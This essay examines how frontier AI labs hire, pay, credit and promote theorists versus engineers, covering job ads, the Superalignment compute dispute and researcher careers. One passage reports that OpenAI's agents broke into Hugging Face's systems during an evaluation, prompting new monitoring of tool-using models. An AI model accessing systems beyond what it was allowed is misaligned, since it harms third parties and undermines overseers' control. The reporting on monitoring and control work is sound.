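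Google DeepMind's job titles are a poor guide to the work. The minimum requirements for *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) include two years of engineering experience with Python but not a doctorate. The person hired will do the analytical work of identifying how misaligned agents could cause harm, then build and attack the controls meant to prevent it. For the much more senior *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), the company wants a PhD or equivalent experience and at least one scientific publication. It would also like five years' experience of taking research ideas through to a product.

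Google DeepMind's main team for risks from AGI is more flexible. In a recent recruitment post, the company says the team has no single type of person in mind and thinks of the job as "member of technical staff", though officially the company has separate titles for scientists and engineers. According to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), the team advises executives about risk, using evaluations and threat models, which are accounts of how a system could cause harm. An engineer with three years' experience could therefore join a team that advises executives, while a theorist who didn't meet the experience requirement would need another way to reach them.

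The closest thing to a theorist's job is Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* (2026). The researcher will study how AI might develop after AGI, including new scaling laws, hard limits on progress and numerical forecasts. The work is mostly analysis and prediction, although the team also develops ways to test systems that outperform people. The job is not specifically about safety, and none of the safety jobs described here is mainly for someone who produces theory.

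That is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a lab that wants only one or two Connectors may approach people it already knows instead of advertising. Hiring needs also change within a year. In 2025, Google DeepMind said its AGI safety team would focus on engineers in its first round of hiring but expected a more even split between engineers and scientists later.

Safety teams may also think they already have enough ideas. Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that working out what safety work to do was less of a challenge than getting it done within the competing constraints of an AI company. If he is right, a safety team should hire people who can build things. But a team that hired on this assumption would have fewer people likely to notice if it was wrong.

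Research jobs, theoretical or not, are a small share of the labs' vacancies. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analyzed the jobs leading labs were advertising in early March 2026. Research accounted for 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work accounted for 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. At OpenAI, technical jobs helping customers adopt AI made up 17% of vacancies, more than twice the share for research.

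Denain and Hutcheson also counted 21 OpenAI jobs in chip development, which they put at 3% of the company's listings. This implies roughly 700 listings, about 50 of them in research. But one listing may lead to ten hires or to none, and vacancies don't show how many researchers a company already employs. The count doesn't separate experimenters from theorists, but it does show that both were competing for management's attention in companies whose hiring was moving toward sales.

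### What automated coding changes

MATS returned to the subject in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 interviews of hiring managers, research leaders and funders. Technical organizations still preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. In 2024, interviewees had made no consistent prediction about future needs.

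This too was a synthesis of impressions, so the two sets of interviews can't be compared as if they were polls. In 2024 "Connector" meant someone who links theory to experiment, but MATS now used it for people who create entirely new research paradigms. More organizations might say they will need Connectors simply because the new description is more impressive.

When a reader asked how well the earlier findings had held up, MATS had not formally checked, but its impression was that labs still wanted Iterators and expected AI to replace much of their work within a few years. It thought labs were therefore looking for people who combined the qualities of both types, or at least Iterators with extremely good research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. This demand may not create many openings for theorists, because an Iterator with better judgment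 could meet it.

The reasoning behind the forecast is simple. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes into writing code, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds up that part. The project then takes

T = (1 − p) + p/s

of its original time. If coding took 60% of the time and AI makes it ten times faster, T is 0.4 + 0.06, or 0.46. Everything except coding used to take 40% of the project and now takes about 87% of it. A lab that wants to go faster still will look for people who are good at the remaining work.

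Coding has become more automated since the interviews. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the company's figure about its own product, and it measures code rather than effort. An engineer may spend a day deciding what Claude should write and checking the result.

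Much of the work left after automation is still engineering, so automation doesn't necessarily make theory the scarce skill. Anthropic found that source control, the system that tracks and combines code changes, became its biggest development bottleneck as the number of changes merged each day grew more than tenfold. It spent five months moving to a new system of its own. According to Hume, the company's performance engineers still have plenty to do, but more of their work is now difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they work correctly and simplifying Claude's code.

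Experienced engineers may even gain the most from AI. The people MATS interviewed said that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones did, because they could recognize a bad design and tell the AI how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted the AI's code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, while demand would grow for research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems. Either a theorist or an engineer with ten years' experience might have research taste and strategic judgment.

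Anthropic has already had to change its tests because of automation. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates taking Hume's test would have done better by handing the whole problem to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all human results within the time limit. Hume changed the test to start at the point where that model had begun to do poorly, and cut the time to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best human score on the new version.

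Some colleagues proposed banning AI from the test. Hume refused, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI at work and should be able to show what they add to it. Others suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude could alone. Hume worried that candidates would spend half the time reading the problem while Claude got far ahead of them, and that their best strategy would be to watch Claude work.

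The replacement is a set of puzzles for a machine with a tiny, unusual instruction set, chosen because Claude had seen little like it in training. Hume says that early scores match the quality of candidates' past work well, but he regrets that the puzzles no longer resemble the job. Candidates must decide whether to build debugging tools, so the test now measures some judgment. It still rewards making a program work efficiently, and Anthropic would learn little from it about someone's ability to analyze a risk.

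References could change who gets hired more than a new test would. MATS found that by late 2025 the strongest hiring signal was a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had worked directly with the candidate. Safety organizations had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they wanted evidence that a new hire could work independently. A colleague who has worked with someone for months can describe that person's taste and reasoning, which a coding test can't measure. This should help Connectors, but only if they can first get a position where a respected researcher will observe them. Fellowships like the one MATS runs provide such positions, but MATS decided in 2024 to favor Iterators for them.

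Some of the labs' safety work is also closed to most outsiders. MATS distinguishes research that explores new safety ideas from the work of building those ideas into products without making the model worse at other things. The labs usually give the second kind of work to engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems.

By the summer of 2026, there were a few signs that job requirements had begun to change. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Safety Oversight, DeepMind* (2026) lists three years' experience of writing code, running experiments and analyzing results with coding agents as a preferred qualification. Few people can have this, because such agents were rudimentary in mid-2023. The preference suggests that Google DeepMind now wants engineers who can direct automated work, though they will still run experiments.

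The two-year forecast that MATS collected runs until late 2027, so the lack of jobs for theorists in 2026 doesn't refute it. A change in interview tasks would be a better early sign. If labs began asking candidates which of ten possible experiments to run, they would be selecting for research taste, while asking where a safety case might be wrong would select for the reasoning that a theoretical safety concern requires.

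## What do pay, computing power and author credit reward?

Hiring tests measure what applicants can do. Pay, access to chips and the names on reports show what a lab rewards after people join. All three leave some public record.

### Salaries and equity

California requires most employers to put a pay range in job advertisements, so outsiders can see base salaries for many jobs in San Francisco. Anthropic advertised $340,000 to $425,000 a year for a *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team*, who would help build an AI system that can do scientific research. The company wanted at least eight years' experience of machine learning research, but only a bachelor's degree or the equivalent. An engineer without a doctorate could therefore earn a very high salary, which fits the claim that engineers have risen in prestige. But the job paid for judging research ideas as well as building distributed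 training systems.

Anthropic's job advertisements make it hard to compare engineers' pay with scientists', because many jobs have both titles and so no separate scientist's salary. In April 2026, ten vacancies had a joint title, including posts in pre-training and alignment. About two dozen were for research engineers alone and five for research scientists alone. The interpretability team was looking for one of each, which would allow a fairer comparison. But both people would probably run experiments, so their salaries would be weak evidence of how the company values analysis.

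Visa filings have a similar limit. An American employer that sponsors a skilled foreign worker usually has to declare the wage, but that figure excludes company shares, which can be worth far more. According to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025), some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, over 20 times the top of Anthropic's advertised range. OpenAI also reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and $20 million or more in extra equity, to people who might otherwise have joined Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI.

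Offers grew during 2025. In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though as a competitor he was not a neutral source. The New York Times then reported that Meta had hired a 24-year-old researcher for about $250 million over four years. He had left a doctoral program and was known for building a model that handles images and text, so the offer rewarded experimental work and did not require a PhD.

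Most reports of this kind don't describe the recipients' work. Nolan calls the people changing jobs engineers in some places and researchers in others, so the article can't show whether engineers earn more than scientists. It is even less useful for comparing experimenters with theorists.

Large offers also reflect what a rival would gain by hiring someone. Google DeepMind reportedly enforces agreements that keep some researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months, and pays them their normal salary to do no work during that time so that other labs don't get their knowledge. A competitor can immediately use what someone knows about how a successful training run was set up. An argument about how a future system might fail is less useful to a competitor, and anyone can read it for free if the theorist publishes it. Experimenters would therefore get larger offers than theorists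 even if their colleagues respected both equally.

Employees don't always go where the pay is highest. Nolan cites a report by SignalFire, an investment firm, which found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic's staff told SignalFire that the company encouraged intellectual debate and gave researchers autonomy. Anthropic's commitment to safety and the popularity of its models may also have attracted people. If autonomy did make the difference, a lab's culture can matter to staff in ways that salary ranges don't show.

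The value of someone's equity also depends on when they joined. Suppose two engineers have the same title and a salary of $400,000, and each received shares worth $1 million on arrival. If the share price rose tenfold between their start dates, the first engineer's shares would be worth $10 million when the second joined. An outsider who knew only their total wealth might think the company valued the first engineer far more highly.

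Equity can also make it expensive to criticize an employer. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, or signed it and broke it. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that it was changing the paperwork. The provision applied to engineers and theorists alike, but employees with valuable shares could be less free to speak than those who had only a salary.

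### Why chips carry standing

Researchers usually want more chips than their lab can give them. In September 2026 OpenAI described compute as "another gating factor for progress" and said it might become more important as other bottlenecks shrank. If AI writes most of the code, a researcher may spend less time programming and more time waiting for permission to run the experiment.

A theorist may need few chips or none, so refused requests for computing power are better evidence of a team's standing than the size of its allocation, particularly when the lab approves similar requests from other teams.

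Managers have to decide on these requests before anyone knows the results. Suppose two teams each want $1 million worth of compute for a project that would be worth $4 million if it succeeded. The expected benefit exceeds the cost only if the chance of success is above 25%. Because the managers trust the first team's leader, they give that team a 40% chance and the second team 20%, so they approve only the first request. Their opinion of the two leaders decided the result, though they may believe they compared the projects on their merits.

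Their trust may be justified, since people who have succeeded before are often more likely to succeed again. But only the first team now has a chance to produce a result that will make its next request easier to approve. A small difference in standing can grow this way without any further difference in ability. A theorist who needs only a modest experiment to test an argument would face the same problem.

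### The Superalignment pledge

The best-documented dispute over compute at a frontier lab grew out of a promise OpenAI made on July 5, 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out, within four years, how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI said it would dedicate to the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the team. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to multiply its work.

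Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But the amount was smaller than many people may have assumed, because the 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", not to any it bought later.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and meant to use 25 of them each year. It would owe the effort 20 units, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly. Now suppose the company kept buying chips and tripled its yearly use. Over four years it would use

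25 + 75 + 225 + 675 = 1,000 units

and could keep its promise by spending 2% of them on superintelligence alignment. These figures are invented, but they show how a pledge of 20% could shrink as a company grew.

The announcement was also unclear about who would get the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so the company could perhaps have counted some of their work toward the total.

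In May 2024, a half-dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. The sources said that leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests, including those for flex compute, even though its total compute was far below the pledge. Bob McGrew, an executive who later praised OpenAI's level playing field for engineers and researchers, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

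According to one source, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team after ten months. But that schedule would have been little use to a team trying to solve its problem within four years, and once disbanded, the team could not receive the rest.

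Leike resigned that month and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He closed by asking OpenAI's staff to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" and to "ship" the cultural change the company needed (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

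The Superalignment team mostly did experiments, so this is not a clear case of engineers defeating theorists. OpenAI had called the team's subject "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and recruited research engineers for it. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and it needed chips to do more work of this kind. If the team's standing was low, that may be because its leaders' colleagues cared less about results that would matter only for future systems, or thought that other experiments would do more for the company. A lack of technical skill was probably not the reason.

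Sutskever's absence is better evidence that standing affected the decisions. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to fire Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI, and Kahn's sources said he had no role in directing the team after that. They believed he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for compute. The team's need for chips had not fallen, but five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board dispute.

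The timing has other explanations, though. Sutskever had just tried to remove the chief executive, so OpenAI's leaders may have become suspicious of the whole team. Other parts of the company may also have needed more chips at the same time. One source said the shortages had troubled the team from the start, before the board dispute. If so, even a founder and chief scientist couldn't get the promised compute. Kahn didn't report how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests, which would help to show whether the team had low standing or the whole company was short of compute.

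Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose with each model. Kahn summarized their approach as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. In their words, "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Lab leaders rarely comment publicly on the relative value of experiment and theory in safety work. Altman and Brockman did so while defending the company against a prominent critic, but they presented the emphasis on testing as their plan and not as an excuse for a shortage.

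### Compute for monitoring

By August 2026, OpenAI had begun to monitor training and evaluations in which its strongest models used tools, and it estimated that this added about 20% to the inference compute it was monitoring. Inference means running a model without changing its parameters.

This percentage can't be compared with the one in the Superalignment pledge. If monitored inference accounted for 30% of a lab's compute, a 20% overhead would add 6% to the total. The monitoring is also meant to detect misbehavior by current models, while the 2023 pledge was for research on controlling much more capable ones. A lab could use a lot of compute for monitoring and almost none for alignment research.

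OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a July evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI was therefore willing to give up a lot of compute and time for safety once an incident had shown the danger, whereas in 2024 the Superalignment team had been asking for compute to prepare for dangers that had not yet appeared.

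The monitoring rules make standing matter less in one respect. When the system flags an activity, reviewers have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the teams are expected to pause the activity. An alarm can thus interrupt an experiment without anyone persuading a manager, but a theorist with no alarm to point to would still have to persuade one.

### Whose names appear on the report

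Academic researchers care a lot about the order of names on a paper. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the professor in charge. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI struggled with this custom because many of its researchers had come from universities, where nobody cares about the authors in the middle, while engineers expected to build one product together. On some papers, OpenAI listed the company itself as first author so nobody could fight over the position. McGrew said this worked well for a time but didn't always make sense.

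He also said that managers sometimes had to ask a researcher to hand over a cherished project, or share credit for a breakthrough the researcher could have made alone, because several talented people would get there faster. These requests put the company's goals ahead of the researcher's reputation. They may be harder to accept for someone who mainly produces ideas, since an engineer on a shared project can still point to the part of the system they built.

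OpenAI asks readers to cite its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as "OpenAI (2023)". The report includes a long list of contributors, grouped by the work they did and ordered alphabetically within each group.

| Part of the project | Heading | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Data | 36 |
| Pre-training | Training run babysitting | 24 |
| Pre-training | Optimization and architecture | 15 |
| Pre-training | Distributed training infrastructure | 14 |
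| Pre-training | Compute cluster scaling | 10 |
| Pre-training | Hardware correctness | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning and alignment | Model safety | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning and alignment | Refusals | 14 |
| Evaluation and analysis | System card and broader impacts analysis | 42 |
| Evaluation and analysis | Safety and policy evaluations | 24 |
| Evaluation and analysis | Capability evaluations | 21 |
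| Evaluation and analysis | Acceleration forecasting | 4 |

Many people appear under several headings, so the numbers can't be added to give the size of a team. A long list may also mean that many people each did a little. But the headings show which kinds of work OpenAI thought worth naming, including jobs that an academic paper would normally mention only in the acknowledgments.

Infrastructure gets especially detailed credit. Pre-training is listed first, with individual titles for 18 core contributors. Ten of these titles concern the machines or the software that ran on them, such as "Throughput lead" and "Uptime and stability lead". Fifteen of the 18 also appear under "Training run babysitting", which means watching a run and dealing with problems as they arise. They include Brockman, the company's president, and Jakub Pachocki, who led pre-training overall. The lab probably did not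 look down on this work, since its most senior technical people were doing it.

Safety work also gets credit. The system card, which describes the model's risks and what OpenAI did about them, has the longest list in the table. The core contributors also include leaders of safety evaluations, alignment and refusals (turning down harmful requests). Most of this work produced something OpenAI could put into the model or the report, such as a test, a set of training examples or a published analysis.

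The GPT-4 Technical Report credits two kinds of prediction quite differently. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss and some of its abilities from much smaller models, and anyone at the company could check those predictions once the training run was over. The report lists two people as capability prediction co-leads, and its conclusion presents the accuracy of these predictions as one of the main achievements.

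The four people listed under "Acceleration forecasting" studied how the release of GPT-4 might speed up competition between labs. Outside forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration. Nobody could check this prediction in the same way, because OpenAI could release GPT-4 only once and would never see what would have happened on a different date. All four also tested the model for weaknesses and contributed to the system card.

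Even a list this detailed can be a bad guide to standing. Sutskever appears only under "Additional contributions", near the end, though he was chief scientist and, by Kahn's account, had more influence over compute than anyone else on his later team. Alec Radford, whom McGrew considers a genius, has no leadership title and appears in the alphabetical lists for data and for the architecture of the vision system.

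OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) uses a similar format. It names 24 people under "Additional leadership", including Sutskever and Leike, who had both resigned by the time the card came out. They kept credit for their past work despite a very public break with the company. But the heading does not show whether someone shaped the model or managed a department.

Other reports have so many authors that a place on the list means little. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000. The first initials of the names at the top spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash", so Google clearly did not order those names by contribution. By contrast, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists no individual authors on its title page.

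Particle physicists also publish papers with thousands of authors, but only when they report experiments on giant machines. Theorists in that field mostly write in small groups, so their names are easy to find. An AI theorist who publishes a separate paper can be just as visible, but one who explains to colleagues why a training method will fail may be named only in a list of thousands, or not at all if the lab keeps the explanation secret.

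Some kinds of experimental work bring more recognition than others. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Nearly all had seen problems in their data cause further problems later in a project. They said careful work on data brought less recognition than work on models, although bad data could ruin a system meant for a field as serious as medicine.

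Data work gets more credit in the GPT-4 list than it did from those practitioners' employers. The list has 36 people under data for pre-training, and ten of the 23 core contributors in reinforcement learning and alignment have titles that mention data. Frontier labs may have learned that good data improves a model in ways that managers can measure. But the recognition went mainly to the employees who organized the data work, and the list doesn't name the contract workers who wrote and rated examples for the model to learn from.

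### Savings and averted failures

If an engineer reduces the cost of a $100 million training run by 1%, the lab saves $1 million. Anyone can compare the old and new code on the same chips, and the engineer can put the result in a performance review.

Now suppose a theorist warns that a flaw in the run's design may ruin it. The lab stops the run, changes the design and completes it successfully. If the theorist was right, the warning saved up to $100 million. But the original design was never run to completion, so colleagues may reasonably suspect that it would have been fine, and the accounts show only the cost of the delay.

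A warning doesn't have to be probable to be valuable. If p is the chance that it is correct, L is the loss it would prevent and D is the cost of acting on it, then the expected gain is

pL − D

If a warning has a 10% chance of preventing a $100 million loss and causes a delay that costs $2 million, its expected value is $8 million, or eight times what the engineer saved. A theorist who gave 20 such warnings, each on a different run, would on average be right twice. The lab would avoid $200 million in losses and spend $40 million on delays. But the theorist would have been wrong 18 times, and nobody could say for certain which two warnings had been correct.

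If the lab ignored all 20 warnings, two runs would fail and everyone would see that the theorist had been right about them, but the lab would already have lost the $200 million. The other 18 predicted failures would not have happened, which would look like a terrible record to anyone who didn't compare the losses with the cost of the delays.

Engineers prevent failures too, and the GPT-4 report credits them for it under headings such as hardware correctness. Their success is easier to see because machines fail often. If a cluster crashed ten times last month and twice this month, colleagues can judge fairly well what the person responsible for stability achieved. A theorist who warns of something that could happen only once has no such record. An engineer who warned of a rare hardware disaster would face the same disadvantage, since it comes from the kind of failure rather than the job title.

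For safety warnings, the loss might also fall mainly on people outside the lab. A model that helped someone attack a hospital's computers could do great harm without reducing the value of the training run that produced it. Even a lab that tracked its own costs perfectly would then underestimate the warning's value.

A theorist can sometimes make a warning easier to check by using the same argument to predict something about a small model. If the flaw should also make the small model's training unstable, an engineer can test that within days, and the theorist will get credit if it happens. But an argument about a system that can deceive its evaluators may not imply anything about a small model that can't.

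## Who is promoted, and can a theorist reach the top?

Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, thought in *Reflections on OpenAI* that the company chose its leaders well, based on their ability to have good ideas and carry them out. Many of them were poor at speaking to the whole staff or at office politics, but he believed this held them back less than it would have elsewhere.

This test favors people who both come up with ideas and carry them out, so an engineer can fail it as easily as a theorist can. An engineer who flawlessly builds a colleague's idea falls short, as does a theorist who describes a brilliant idea in a memo but never carries it out.

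OpenAI gave its researchers a lot of freedom to meet this standard. When French-Owen arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one. The head of Codex, the company's coding agent, told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive" who chose a project and saw how it turned out. A theorist could do well there, because nobody had to approve the research question. But a theorist who needed help with an experiment had to interest a colleague in the question, and French-Owen says that problems people considered boring or solved usually got no attention.

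He also thought that good research managers were rare and extremely influential. The best ones saw how separate research efforts fitted together and combined them in a bigger training run. This resembles the skill of what MATS called a Connector, so a person with theoretical breadth might be promoted for using it, provided that the work produced a model.

French-Owen used the phrase "code wins" to describe how OpenAI settled engineering questions. The team that planned to do the work usually decided how to design the software, with no central committee. This made the company fast but left it with about half a dozen libraries for tasks such as managing queues. Under this rule, an analyst who spots a flaw in a design has little influence unless they also offer to write the alternative. But French-Owen was describing the codebase, so his remark isn't evidence of how OpenAI's leaders settled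 disputes about research or safety.

He saw promotion mainly from the product side. The Codex team had about eight engineers, four researchers and five other people, and built its product in seven weeks, which is too short for most theoretical work to produce results. He warns that research, product and sales staff worked on very different timescales, and notes that OpenAI had begun to hire more of its senior leaders from outside.

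### Two physicists at Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, began as a theoretical physicist. His 2009 Harvard thesis, *Aspects of Holography*, concerned theories that describe a region of space entirely by what happens on its boundary. He became a physics professor at Johns Hopkins, then consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-3. He also helped discover the scaling laws, which labs could immediately use to decide how to allocate their compute. Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD* says that this research revolutionized the industry, though the foundation may be biased because it once gave him a fellowship.

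According to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026), Kaplan's current job includes evaluating models and reducing their risks. His co-founder Sam McCandlish, who has a Stanford doctorate in theoretical physics, prepares Anthropic's increasingly large models.

Their work at OpenAI shows how a physicist's habits could be useful to a lab. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues asked how many examples a model should process before each update to its parameters. This number is the batch size, and they derived an estimate of the largest useful one:

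B ≈ tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the gradient averaged over all the data, which determines the direction of the update, and tr(Σ) measures how much the gradients from individual examples vary. The more they vary, the larger the batch a lab needs to average out the noise and find the right direction. Below B, a lab can add chips to process more examples at once, and training time falls almost in proportion. Far above B, extra chips bring little benefit. McCandlish and Kaplan's team tested the estimate on tasks from recognizing digits to playing the video game Dota 2. A lab can use theory of this kind to decide how many chips to buy for a run, and its managers don't have to wait years to find out whether the theory was right.

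Anthropic seems to have valued its founders about equally. Before the company went public in 2026, Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* reported that Kaplan owned 242.4 million shares. Tom Brown, who had led research engineering at OpenAI and now oversees Anthropic's computing infrastructure, owned about 244 million. The founders also have formal authority through a company made up of the seven of them, which holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, though an independent trust can elect most of the board.

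Kaplan and McCandlish, both theoretical physicists, started at the top of Anthropic as co-founders. Their careers show that experienced colleagues at OpenAI wanted to found a lab with them, but not how far a theorist who joined Anthropic as employee number 2,000 would be promoted.

### OpenAI's chief scientist

Jakub Pachocki rose through the ranks. He has a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Carnegie Mellon, where he worked on algorithms whose speed can be proved. In a 2016 paper, he and four colleagues studied the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a given set of points. They proved that a computer could find it to high accuracy in time almost proportional to the amount of data.

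Pachocki joined OpenAI in 2017 and did very different work there. According to OpenAI (2024), he led the development of GPT-4 and of OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, and was instrumental in turning the company toward scaling. He became chief scientist in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever left. In his message to staff, Sam Altman praised Sutskever's "brilliance and vision" and said that Pachocki had run many of the company's most important projects. The difference in wording means little, because people choose different compliments for a farewell and a promotion. But Pachocki's record fits French-Owen's account of who rose.

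Pachocki was also an exceptional programmer who won Google's Code Jam, an international programming contest, in 2012. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that he typed all his own code until recently and didn't even use autocomplete. His career therefore can't show whether OpenAI would have promoted an equally good theorist who couldn't program.

That question may matter less as AI takes over more programming. Pachocki said AI could now finish in a weekend experiments that would have taken him a week to code, though he wouldn't let it design a whole system. A theorist with modest programming skill may now be able to implement a good idea alone, and so meet a standard they could not have met in 2024.

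Pachocki, who trained as a theorist, still held OpenAI's most senior scientific job in November 2026. That month, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*, he proposed common limits on how capable labs should make their models.

### Greg Yang and Sébastien Bubeck

Greg Yang studied mathematics at Harvard and then worked at Microsoft, where he analyzed what happens to neural networks as their layers become infinitely wide. No real network has infinite width, but the analysis led to a practical form of hyperparameter transfer. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues explained why the best learning rate usually changes as a network grows, and how to correct for it. For the hidden layers of a network trained with Adam, the main correction is

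η(wide) = η(narrow) × n(narrow) / n(wide)

where n is the width of a layer. A network 16 times as wide gets one sixteenth of the learning rate in those layers, and the method also adjusts the output layer and the initial parameters. Yang's team found good settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them for one with 6.7 billion. The search cost about 7% as much compute as training the large model once, and the result beat the published version of GPT-3 of the same size.

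Yang co-founded xAI in 2023. At its launch he wrote that a "theory of everything" for large neural networks would be central to the next stage of AI. Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) reported that he stepped down in January 2026 after a diagnosis of Lyme disease and became an informal adviser. His departure is poor evidence that xAI had lost interest in theory. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported that six of the twelve founders had left by February, including one who had overseen infrastructure and another who had led the reasoning team.

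Bubeck made his name in the part of machine learning that LeCun compared to looking for keys under a streetlight. He wrote a monograph on minimizing convex functions and another on bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines without knowing how much each pays. Theorists measure a strategy by its regret after n plays:

R(n) = nμ* − E[μ(I₁) + … + μ(Iₙ)]

Here μ* is the average payout of the best machine, μ(Iₜ) is the average payout of the machine the gambler picks at play t, and E is the expected value. With a good strategy, the gambler learns fast enough that regret grows much more slowly than n. Bubeck's monograph collected proofs of how slowly regret can grow.

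Microsoft hired him from Princeton in 2014 and eventually put him in charge of its Machine Learning Foundations group. Microsoft's profile of him in that job mentions his prizes and monographs but no products, so he is the best example here of a company promoting someone for theory. But his group was in Microsoft Research, which has long encouraged academic work, and he was not running the company's development of large models.

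He got his more senior jobs after he changed subjects. He led the development of Phi, a family of small language models. Silicon Republic's *Microsoft VP of AI research leaves to join OpenAI* describes them as aiming to nearly match large models with far less compute. The main idea was to train on very good data, which doesn't follow from bandit theory. Bubeck also led a widely discussed 2023 study of GPT-4's abilities. Microsoft made him a vice president for generative AI research at the start of 2024. By then, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Poaches Leading Microsoft AI Expert in Coup for ChatGPT*, his website said he wanted to understand how intelligence emerges in language models and use that understanding to improve them.

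He moved to OpenAI later that year, and outsiders can't easily tell how senior he is there. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Mathematics* (2026) gives his title as just "Technical Staff", while Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* describes him as the head of the company's mathematical research. Both may be correct, because a title that everyone shares doesn't show who is in charge. Even his mathematics is now part of developing the models. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he and a colleague present the subject as a crucial test of progress toward AGI.

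The careers of Kaplan, Pachocki, Yang and Bubeck show that people with theoretical training can reach the top, but not whether that training is a disadvantage. These four are easy to find because they succeeded. To measure a disadvantage, someone would have to compare how common theoretical training is among a lab's leaders with how common it is among all the researchers who might have become leaders, and no lab publishes these figures. If half the researchers had such training but only a tenth of the leaders did, it would be a serious handicap, yet outsiders would see the same few successful theorists as they would if the share were a tenth in both groups.

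### Meta's reorganization

In June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, created Meta Superintelligence Labs and chose Alexandr Wang to lead it. Wang had dropped out of MIT and built Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in the deal that brought him over. In July, Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had helped build ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI, as the new organization's chief scientist. LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR, the Meta research lab he had founded in 2013, but now reported to Wang.

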